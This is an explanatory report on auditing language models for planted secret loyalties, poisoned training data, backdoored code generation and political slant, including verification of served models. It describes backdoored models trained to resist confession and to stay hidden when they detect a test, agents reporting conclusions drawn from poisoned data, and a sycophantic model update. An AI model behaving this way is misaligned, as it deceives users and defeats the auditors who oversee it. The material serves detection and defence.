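These rates probably overstate the agents' ability, because the agents knew that every model had something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The benchmark has no clean models, so it can't be used to measure a false positive rate. How a model was trained affected the success rate more than which tool the agent used. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On these models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

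### What the auditor has to know already

Lamerton and Roger used their test models, which were loyal to a politician, to find out how much an auditor must know beforehand to detect a narrow secret loyalty. The three main models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

They tried five fixed techniques: direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled private reasoning, plain text completion, and making the model write both sides of the conversation. They wrote ten prompts by hand for each technique and ran each prompt three times. They also ran 20 Petri audits of every model at each level of knowledge.

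| Level | What the auditor knows | Best fixed technique on any main model | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from untrained models |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% | No clear difference |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% | No clear difference |
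| 5 | Principal and condition | 33% | Behaviour appeared in 40–50% of audits |

At each of the first three levels, the fixed techniques drew 150 answers from every model without a success, so their true average success rate is probably no higher than about 2%. Even knowing the condition didn't help, perhaps because most of the techniques question the model about itself instead of putting it in the situation where the behaviour would appear. Petri can simulate that situation, but at level 3 it still had to guess the politician.

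Level 5 is closer to confirming an accusation than to an audit. The test models behaved as trained less often in Petri's improvised conversations than in those written for evaluation. Lamerton and Roger think their training produced an unusually narrow behaviour. A better-resourced attacker might produce a behaviour that activates more reliably, which would be more dangerous but also easier to catch once an auditor found the right situation.

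The zeros also depend on a strict definition. An answer to a direct question counted only if it named the politician, the condition and the behaviour. A vague admission of loyalty to "a leader" did not count, although a real auditor might have followed it up.

The strictness was justified because models invent things under questioning. The judge flagged 106 answers to the fixed techniques across all models and levels, but hand-checking confirmed only 71. After that check, the untrained models had no detections at any level.

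Petri's false signals were harder to remove, and at level 5 they made the smallest untrained model look more loyal than its trained counterpart. Small models are easily persuaded to help with almost anything, so an auditor model that persistently plays a politician's angry supporter will often get their help. In an earlier post about the experiment, Lamerton and Roger report that untrained models looked at least as bad as trained ones when Petri searched without specific knowledge. They suspect that training had made the models better behaved in general, because it included many similar requests that they should refuse.

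Anyone who audits a model this way therefore has to run the same conversations with a reference model, and for many commercial models no outsider has one.

### Reading the training data instead

The same loyalty was much easier to find in the training data. To test data screening, Lamerton and Roger drew 100 samples at each of three levels of dilution. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each sample from 1 to 5, without any hint about the politician or the planted behaviour.

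| Poisoned share of the data | Samples rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The monitor raised two false alarms each time, so its false positive rate stayed at about 2% while precision fell. The three draws would be expected to contain about 12, six and three poisoned samples, so the top rating caught between a third and a half of them. These numbers are so small that one sample more or less would change the percentages a lot.

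Reading the data worked because the poisoned conversations were blatant. Anyone who opened one would have seen an assistant giving practical advice on political violence, which has no innocent explanation in fine-tuning data. A single confirmed example would justify a full investigation, so low precision matters less here than for a detector whose alarms are hard to check.

The advantage would shrink if poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the data. If 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the monitor kept a 40% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate, it would flag 100 poisoned examples and about 2,000 clean ones. One reviewer could still read those in a few days. Poison that looks harmless, such as the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments, would get past both the monitor and the reviewer.

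Behavioural audits did even worse on the models trained with diluted data. The fixed techniques never exceeded 3.3% at level 4, and Petri elicited the behaviour in three of 300 audits across all levels and all three models. Yet the loyalty appeared in 56–65% of suitable conversations. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring the data and white-box auditing are likely to be necessary alongside black-box techniques, although they did not test any white-box method.

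### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a planted behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. If p is that probability, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

or about 30,000 conversations. An auditor who stops after 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of a single sighting. Meanwhile, an assistant that handles a million conversations a day would show the behaviour to about 100 users daily.

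Software can easily hold 30,000 conversations with a model, but someone has to find the ones that contain the behaviour. On average, there would be three. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would also flag about 30 others, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct.

Targeted scenarios can greatly reduce the number of conversations an auditor needs. The rate of one in 10,000 could arise because the activating condition occurs in one conversation in 7,000 and the behaviour then follows 70% of the time, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's test models. If the auditor creates the condition every time, three conversations give a 97% chance of seeing the behaviour. If the auditor has a list of 200 possible conditions that includes the right one, testing each three times takes 600 conversations. Even if only one targeted scenario in 100 meets the condition, about 430 conversations give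 a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour.

An auditor who must guess both the principal and the condition would have 1,000 combinations to test if there were 50 possible principals and 20 conditions. At 20 Petri audits per combination, the number Lamerton and Roger used, this would take 20,000 long conversations, plus the same tests on a clean model. They consider a brute-force search impractical and suggest starting with the principals who have the strongest motive and the means.

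Seeing a suspicious behaviour once doesn't prove that a model was manipulated, since models that weren't manipulated sometimes give the same answers. The auditor has to show that the suspect model gives them more often, which takes a larger sample. If the behaviour appears in 10 of 20 audits, the true rate could be between about 30% and 70%.

### Scanning coding models for planted flaws

Auditing by behaviour is easier when experts agree on what counts as a bad answer, as they largely do for insecure code. A poisoned coding model might complete a program with code that skips a security check, such as confirming that a website is genuine before sending data to it. The program would still run, so a busy programmer might not notice.

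*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* presents CodeScan, which looks for vulnerabilities planted in a model's generated code without needing the weights or the trigger. It builds on BAIT, a scanner that searches for the planted reply from its first token. BAIT compares completions word by word, which works badly for code because the same flaw can appear with different variable names. Clean models also repeat themselves, for example when listing the months of the year.

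To use CodeScan, the auditor names a type of flaw and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would normally complete safely. CodeScan adds the same token to all 20 and collects the completions. It converts each line into a diagram of its grammatical structure, with names and values replaced by placeholders, and checks whether one structure dominates. If one does, a second language model examines the shared code for the named flaw. CodeScan raises an alarm if the second model finds the flaw, and otherwise moves on to the next token.

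The main tests covered three types of flaw and used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about 7 billion parameters. CodeScan flagged all the poisoned models, and its precision figures imply that it recovered the correct insecure code in 81 of them. It wrongly flagged two of the clean models, a false positive rate of 7.4%, although with so few clean models the true rate could be above 20%. BAIT wrongly flagged 70% of the clean models. A scan with CodeScan took just under an hour on average.

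The researchers also tried to evade CodeScan by using fewer poisoned examples, but it could still recover the flaw even when there were so few that the attack itself rarely worked. In a model with three differently written versions of the same flaw, CodeScan found two and missed the third, which rarely appeared in the model's answers.

CodeScan can't find a type of flaw that isn't on the list. Most of its false alarms came from the second language model, which sometimes misclassified incomplete or harmless code as vulnerable. False alarms would be much more common in an equivalent scanner for political slant, because the second model would have to judge whether an opinion is unfair.

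### When the model recognises the test

An audit is informative only if the model behaves in it as it does with real users. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it by asking models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored a ROC-AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. More capable models have appeared since, so that figure probably understates how well current models recognise tests.

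Automated audits are easy to recognise because the auditor model invents everything in them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) lists contrived events and inconsistencies among the clues. For example, an invented company file system may contain only six files, including a memo confessing to fraud, while real company systems are large and contain mostly routine material.

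Much of the recent work on Petri tries to remove such clues. Petri 2.0 added measures to make scenarios more realistic, and other researchers have given the auditor model real codebases to draw on. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* goes further by starting from a recorded coding session with a real user and letting the target continue from the middle. Anthropic did something similar for its Mythos 5 model, using selected sessions from its own staff.

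Real transcripts make the opening of a test believable, but the auditor still has to introduce an opportunity for the model to misbehave. This is fairly easy when testing whether a coding agent will delete files without permission. It is harder when testing for loyalty to a politician, because few recorded coding sessions would lead the model to mention one.

An attacker can also plant behaviour that stays hidden when the model detects a test. The activating condition in Lamerton and Roger's models included signs that the user was genuine and not a researcher. The auditor who needed three conversations in the earlier calculation would need 42 if the model treated nine in ten as tests and behaved normally in those. If the model detected every test, no number of audit conversations would reveal the behaviour.

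An auditor with white-box access can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this by adjusting a model's internal activity so that it acted as if it were deployed. An auditor with only black-box access can estimate how recognisable the tests are by mixing audit transcripts with transcripts of real use and asking a capable model to pick out the tests. If it usually succeeds, the auditor should make the scenarios more realistic before trusting an audit that finds no problems.

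## Measuring whether answers favour a government, company or person

Some manipulated models have no trigger and give every user slightly warmer answers about one government, company or politician in ordinary conversations. An auditor has to prove this slant by comparing how often the answers favour that party with how often they favour others in the same position.

### Paired prompts

The auditor writes prompts in pairs that differ only in the party they mention. For the recipe assistant, one prompt might be "Guests complained about my Brackley's marmalade. Should I change brands?" and the other would replace Brackley's with Dunmore's, an invented rival. A useful set mixes factual questions, requests for advice, summaries and persuasive writing, because a model may be careful in direct answers but less careful in other tasks. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study by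 the testing company Vals AI, found that some models used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China when helping with routine tasks.

Swapping names is a poor test when the parties really differ. An honest answer about human rights in China shouldn't match one about Belgium. One solution is to supply the facts, for example with a one-page account of a minister taking a bribe that is identical except for the country, and ask the model for a headline. For questions about the real world, the auditor needs other models to answer the same pairs. The slant is then the amount by which the suspect model's gap between parties A and B exceeds theirs:

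slant = (suspect's rate for A − suspect's rate for B) − (others' rate for A − others' rate for B)

If the suspect model recommends Brackley's in 15% of answers and Dunmore's in 10%, the gap is five percentage points. If other models recommend them in 9% and 8%, their gap is one point, so the suspect model's slant towards Brackley's is four points.

For a test in several languages, one translator should translate the prompts and another translate them back, since a loaded word in one version would create a difference unrelated to the model. The auditor also needs several wordings of each question. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested changed its stance on at least one topic after a simple paraphrase, and that Mistral's model reversed its stance on 11. The auditor runs each wording several times, in a new conversation each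 time, and records the model version, date, system prompt and settings. Running the same prompts on earlier versions shows whether the slant is new.

Scoring should be blind, so software replaces the parties' names with placeholders, shuffles the answers and hides which model wrote them. Scorers can sometimes still tell which party an answer concerns, because a mention of Tiananmen Square points to China without naming it. A judge model from a different developer scores every answer, and people score a random sample to check the judge's scores.

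Refusals need their own category because the way they are scored can change the result. Ozerov's scale runs from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most), and readers can choose whether a refusal counts as 0, counts as +1 or is excluded. If a model gives 20 favourable answers, 20 critical ones and 60 refusals, it scores 0 when refusals count as 0 and +0.6 when they count as +1.

### Sample size

To tell apart two rates, p₁ and p₂, the auditor needs about n answers for each party:

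n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ sets the significance level, the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and is 1.96 for 5%. The value of z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80%. For rates of 15% and 10%:

n = 2.80² × (0.1275 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 680

Smaller differences cost much more. To distinguish 12.5% from 10%, the auditor would need about 2,500 answers for each party.

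The formula assumes that every answer is independent of the others, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers to each prompt, and ρ measures how alike those answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (identical). With ten answers per prompt and ρ at 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the auditor needs about 1,900 answers for each party, from 190 prompts. At that value of ρ, even a thousand answers to one prompt provide no more information than five independent answers, so a study needs at least 136 prompts however often it repeats them. Prompts about the same event also partly repeat one another, so the auditor should treat them as a group.

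Dependence between the two halves of a pair, however, is useful. Some questions draw favourable answers whichever party they name, and comparing answers within each pair removes that effect. If a model favours both parties in 60 of 1,000 pairs, only the first in 90 and only the second in 40, the rates are still 15% and 10%. With answers matched this closely, about 400 pairs would be enough to detect the difference.

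Judge errors increase the required sample size, n, further. If a judge recognises 90% of favourable answers and wrongly marks 5% of the others as favourable, true rates of 15% and 10% would be measured as 17.75% and 13.5%. The gap shrinks from 5 to 4.25 percentage points, and n rises from 680 to about 1,140.

Testing many parties raises the chance of a false positive. If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 parties at 5% significance and the model favours none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the required sample size, n, to about 1,300.

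### State narratives in Chinese models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four US models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the US models. The test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site.

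CAISI tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, that November. This time it calculated the percentage of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on each question that the model's answer agreed with, and reported the average as a "CCP alignment score". CAISI had added questions since September, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

A larger academic experiment supports CAISI's finding that the language of the prompt matters. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examines whether models that accept both pictures and text frame their answers as the Chinese state does. Across 21,708 trials, the odds of such framing were 3.67 times as high for Chinese prompts as for English ones, after adjusting for where the model came from and how the researchers put the question. Every model showed the increase under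 both of the judge models used for scoring. The table shows these results beside CAISI's. The figures for DeepSeek V3.1 come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

| Models and measure | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, agreement with misleading talking points | 12% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, agreement with talking points | 26% | 7% |
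| Vision-language models, state-aligned framing | 16.0% | 5.9% |

*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by contrast, found that three Chinese chatbots gave almost the same refusals and official lines in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin across more than 100 prompts. The questions may have been so sensitive that the chatbots followed the official line nearly every time, which would have hidden any difference between languages.

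Other researchers have reported much higher rates than CAISI. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, describes a benchmark by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, covering 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to only 17–41% of the questions. Such percentages are hard to interpret without the scoring rule, because Aleph Alpha counted deflections and refusals as failures along with answers that repeated official doctrine, whereas CAISI counted agreement with particular claims.

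Counting refusals alone would miss most of the slant. In the vision-language experiment, models refused slightly less often in Chinese (3.4%) than in English (4.9%), even though their framing in Chinese was much closer to the state's. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) had people read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models. The model from Alibaba's Qwen family gave propaganda framing in 94% of its answers, but a test that counted only refusals would have rated it as open. DeepSeek's model gave propaganda framing in 78% of its answers.

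A refusal can also have an innocent reason. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with propaganda, so a refusal normally counts in a model's favour. To check whether Chinese models were refusing because the requests were harmful or because of their subject, the researchers added 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like other political content. The researchers attribute part of the results for two Chinese developers' models to censorship.

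Ozerov's study shows that an auditor has to hold many other conditions constant. Telling Chinese models that a US company was using them generally made them less pro-China. Forcing yes-or-no answers changed some results substantially and led more models to reason about what the test expected. Running the Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically made them refuse less and state official positions less often. A score from testing a model in a chat window therefore may not apply to a product built on that model.

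Fine-tuning a Chinese model outside China doesn't reliably remove the slant. Ozerov found lower scores in some altered versions of Qwen, although the original model's slant sometimes returned. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance.

CAISI's figures don't show a trend, because neither CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro nor the UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of Kimi K3 gives a narrative score. They also cover only one government's talking points, so they can't show whether US models favour the US government. CAISI's own government has a stake in the answer, since the US commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

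American models aren't a neutral baseline in any case. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, gave ten commercial models the same political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws. Some American models behaved as though those restrictions applied to users elsewhere.

### Developers' tests of their own models

AI companies mostly test their own models for slant between left and right. The most fully described test is in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair making the same request from opposing political positions. One pair concerned Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks included essays, analysis and jokes.

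Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, mainly for even-handedness, meaning whether the model helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as roughly equal.

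How the models rank depends on the measure. Llama 4 scored lowest on even-handedness by a wide margin, but it acknowledged opposing views in 31% of answers, about as often as Grok 4 (34%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (35%).

A Claude model might favour Claude when grading it, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness in 92% of cases, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another in 85%. Two models can still miss the same problems, however closely they agree. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest gap between the two graders was for Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but ignored the request.

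The comparison between companies is less reliable than the grading. Anthropic ran its own models with the system prompt from its consumer app, which includes an instruction to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make a noticeable difference. The test also deals mainly with US politics and covers only the first answer in a conversation.

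OpenAI has published a similar claim. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own tests found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of the company's earlier models.

Such tests are poorly suited to finding a planted preference, because an average over 150 topics hides the result for any single topic. A model that was even-handed on 149 topics and completely one-sided on the last would lose less than one percentage point from its average score. Left-right pairs also can't show whether a model favours the company that made it. Auditors looking for a secret loyalty would need hundreds of answers about each government, company or person they suspect the model of favouring, and should report each result separately.

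### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with a display of the searches the model made before answering. Within days, users noticed that questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict sent it to look up Elon Musk's posts on his social network, X. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced this by demanding a one-word answer on which side Grok supported. He then asked Grok for its system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. He suspected that the model knew who owned xAI and had worked out for itself that Musk's opinion was relevant.

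xAI gave a similar explanation. It said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the system prompt. If that account is right, nobody planted a loyalty, yet users who asked for Grok's view could still have received Musk's.

The outsiders needed far fewer answers than a statistical test would, because a search for Musk's posts is much clearer evidence of favouritism than a warm tone. An auditor could build a paired test from their discovery by asking a model both "What do you think about immigration?" and "What are the main arguments about immigration?", then counting how often it searches for its owner's name after each question. Anthropic's even-handedness test, which scored Grok 4 at 96% four months later, doesn't measure whose opinions a model consults.

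The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found comparable evidence in Qwen3, an Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning, according to the think tank CEIAS. When questions concerned China, the model's reasoning included rules such as "Avoid any negative or critical statements", but for the United States, Kenya or Belgium the rule was to be "neutral and objective". Auditors can't rely on finding such rules, since many companies hide the reasoning and an attacker could train a model to leave them out.

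### Slant from search results and datasets

A chatbot with search can give slanted answers because its sources are slanted. To find out whether the problem is in the model or its sources, an auditor can run the same prompts with search off, with search on, and with a fixed set of documents that the auditor has chosen. The auditor needs to save the retrieved pages each time because the pages and search results may change within a week.

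The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately feeding propaganda to chatbots.

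Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues challenged that conclusion later in 2025, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In their test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They argued that such references appear mainly when reliable outlets have published little on a subject, so the search engine finds hardly anything else. A test built entirely around one network's claims will find more of them than a broader test, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Neither rate shows that the publishers changed a model's weights.

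The same issue arises with state media more generally. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, finds that American chatbots disproportionately cite state-aligned outlets on international conflicts. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), it attributes this to the outlets publishing a great deal, having no paywalls and spreading their articles through other media. A chatbot could therefore favour them even if nobody had targeted it. An auditor can test this by adding good independent articles on the subject to the fixed set of documents. If the slant disappears, the likely cause was a lack of independent sources.

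FDD's comment to the US Federal Trade Commission also argues that consumers can't tell whether a model's training data is unbiased. It cites an experiment in *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), but that experiment did not poison any training data. It gave AI research agents a chance to find a poisoned dataset online. The agents reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the manipulation in only 6%.

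The researchers altered existing datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. For each subject, they made one version that contradicted the original finding and another that exaggerated it. They placed these in private repositories that looked public to the agents, then gave the agents research questions that didn't mention any dataset. They tested every combination of three agents, five subjects, two versions and three wordings five times, for a total of 450 runs.

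The agents retrieved the altered data in 84% of runs. In 49.56% of all runs, the final report presented the false finding without a warning. This rate was 62% for Google's Gemini CLI, 55% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 31% for OpenAI's Codex. Both versions succeeded about equally often, which suggests that an attacker could push a conclusion in either direction. Sometimes an agent that had both datasets criticised the methods of the genuine one.

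Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences in another 450 runs. Telling the agent to behave like a rigorous scientist reduced successful attacks to 16.67%, and a structured check of the data's origin reduced them to zero. For this check, the agent received a warning that the data might be poisoned and looked for papers that cited the dataset, signs that others used it, statistical oddities and conflicts with related data. It still used the altered data in 40% of runs, but never presented the false conclusion without a caveat. The strongest clues were disagreement with other datasets and simple anomalies such as impossible values. The researchers had made the alterations with little effort, so a more careful forgery could be harder to spot.

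Inspecting these models' training data would have revealed nothing wrong. An auditor investigating such a case needs the retrieved files and the record of where the agent found them.

### Comparing models without a neutral baseline

The measurements above rest on their designers' ideas of an unbiased answer. Ozerov's definition of a pro-China answer explicitly includes one that flatters the Chinese government when judged from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. That government would presumably choose another standard. Anthropic treats symmetry between two sides as the ideal but concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that the company is following current US political demands, which now include federal rules on the neutrality of AI systems that the government buys. Symmetry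 can also conflict with accuracy, because a model counts as even-handed if it defends a true claim and a false one equally well.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoid the question by measuring how far a model departs from its peers. A separate program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar content lie close together. The deviation on one question is the average distance from the suspect's answer to those of the other models:

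deviation = average of distance(suspect's answer, other model's answer)

The researchers average each model's distance over all the questions and test whether the suspect model's average is significantly higher than its peers'. Distance doesn't show how the answers differ, so a judge model also scores each answer for features such as evasiveness and framing. The researchers then subtract the other models' median score from the suspect's.

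The first test put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to eight models and services. The answers from DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own site differed significantly from the rest, but those from the version hosted by Amazon didn't. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about sensitive US issues. On 50 questions about Meta, Meta's own chatbot deviated, but the downloadable Llama 4 model behind it did not. This is good evidence that something differs between each company's service and the version available elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a filter, an instruction or different weights.

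To check the method, Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's service and from Claude. The measured deviation rose steadily as the share of DeepSeek answers increased from 25% to 100%, so the method responds to how strong a slant is as well as whether there is one.

The statistical test assumes that the questions are independent, but a single model wrote them all, ten per category in the DeepSeek test. The results are therefore probably less certain than calculated, for the reason given earlier about similar prompts. The method can also produce false positives. For example, DeepSeek-R1 deviated on questions about censorship by Meta, where DeepSeek has no obvious interest to protect.

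The choice of comparison models matters even more. Most were Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a Chinese set might have given different results. If all the models share a bias, comparing them will not reveal it. This is a realistic danger, according to Prospect's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, which describes a 2026 study in *Nature* of the text used to train language models. Documents from Chinese state media were more than ten times as common as those from Chinese Wikipedia. Models including ChatGPT and Claude gave answers favourable to the Chinese government, especially in Chinese, though their developers need not have intended this.

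An auditor can detect such a bias by comparing a model's answers in different languages, without first deciding what a neutral answer would be. GLM-Z1, a Chinese model tested in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 politically sensitive prompts in English. In Chinese, it refused the ones on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The English answers show that the model has the information it withholds from people who ask in Chinese.

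Auditors can also compare successive versions of a model. China Media Project (2025) cites data from SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit that tests what models will discuss, showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released by then. Later tests by CAISI also found R1-0528 to be the most censored of the Chinese models they covered. A jump between versions doesn't show who ordered the change, but it lets an auditor narrow the search to the period between the two releases.

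## Checking that the model in service is the one that was tested

An audit covers one set of weights running in one configuration, and the operator can change either the next day without changing the model's name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, saying that its training had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

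Ristea and Mavroudis turn this into a condition. A name i is stable over some context C, such as six months or one country, if it leads to the same configuration s on every occasion c:

r(i; c) = s for every c in C

The configuration includes the weights, system prompt, filters, document sources, settings, hardware and serving software. If the configuration in service differs from the one tested, an audit can accurately describe a system that can no longer be found.

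OpenAI came closest to a solution with its "system fingerprint", a code sent with each answer that identified the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, four of them dated versions that users expect to stay the same. They recorded between 37 and 223 different codes per name, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a model's answers. Routine work on OpenAI's machines or software could also alter the code, so a new code doesn't necessarily mean that the weights changed. Because the code changes so often, users can't rely on it to spot a change that matters. OpenAI's documentation now marks the field as deprecated.

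### Hashes and signatures

A company can keep much better records itself, using the same kind of hash that protects training data. The usual hash is a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An auditor can record the hash of the weights they tested, and the machine that serves users can compute the hash of the file it loads. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

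This fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the recorded hash. A digital signature prevents that by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) = true or false

Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes the second step, but anyone can carry out that step.

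The company can sign the configuration too. It hashes the weights, the system prompt, each filter, the settings and the list of permitted sources, then signs the list of hashes. If someone changes one comma in the system prompt, the prompt's hash will no longer match the one in the signed list.

A valid signature doesn't rule out poisoning before the company signed the file, and a thief with the private key can sign anything. An auditor also can't use a correctly signed file in storage to determine which model is answering users, unless the serving machines check the signature.

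### From the training run to the user

Each link between training and the user needs its own check, because a later one can't make up for a missing earlier one.

| Link | Check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Two people approve every change to data, code or settings, and a log that nobody can edit records it | Poison in approved data; two people working together |
| Finished weights | The company signs the file, and auditors test the signed version | A model poisoned before signing |
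| Release | Several teams approve the model that goes into service | A manager who can overrule them |
| Configuration | A signed list covers the prompt, filters, sources and settings | Outside web pages that change after approval |
| Serving machines | Few people can alter them, and they verify signatures when loading the model and regularly afterwards | Tampering with the verification software |
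| Alerts | A separate team hears at once about any mismatch | An alert that the team ignores |

The checks protect the model only if different people control them. If one administrator can edit the system prompt, sign the new list and switch off the alert, all three safeguards depend on that person. Approval also has to be quick, because operators often edit prompts and filters for legitimate reasons, and staff who wait days for a signature will probably start asking for exceptions.

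Outsiders would still have to trust the company's account of all this. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger arrangement called attestation, in which the model runs inside a protected part of the processor. The hardware measures the weights and configuration at the start and ties that measurement to a key that signs each answer. An auditor could then confirm that an answer came from the tested configuration without seeing the weights. Attestation doesn't protect against a company that controls the whole attestation system, and Ristea and Mavroudis think it would take substantial engineering to run at commercial scale. A mathematical proof of each answer would need less trust but is too slow. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

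### Repeating the training steps

A training log contains only what the trainer declared, so someone could log a clean batch of examples and train on a poisoned one. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch this, called proof-of-training-steps.

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the software gives the model a batch of examples d, calculates how the prediction error L depends on the weights W, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it:

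W(after) = W(before) − η∇L(W(before); d)

Here η controls the size of the adjustment. The trainer gives the auditor the weights before and after the step, along with the batch, the settings and the random numbers. The auditor repeats the step and accepts the trainer's result if it is close enough:

‖W(auditor) − W(trainer)‖ < ε

Honest repetitions also differ slightly, so the auditor runs some and sets the threshold ε just above the usual differences.

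To save computing time, the auditor recalculates only the last layer or the last few. This works for a single step because the auditor and the trainer start from the same weights, so the last layer's adjustment is the same whether or not the earlier layers change. Over several steps, the trainer's early layers change while the auditor's stay frozen, so their last-layer adjustments can differ. Seddik and colleagues found that detection got worse as each check covered more steps, up to four.

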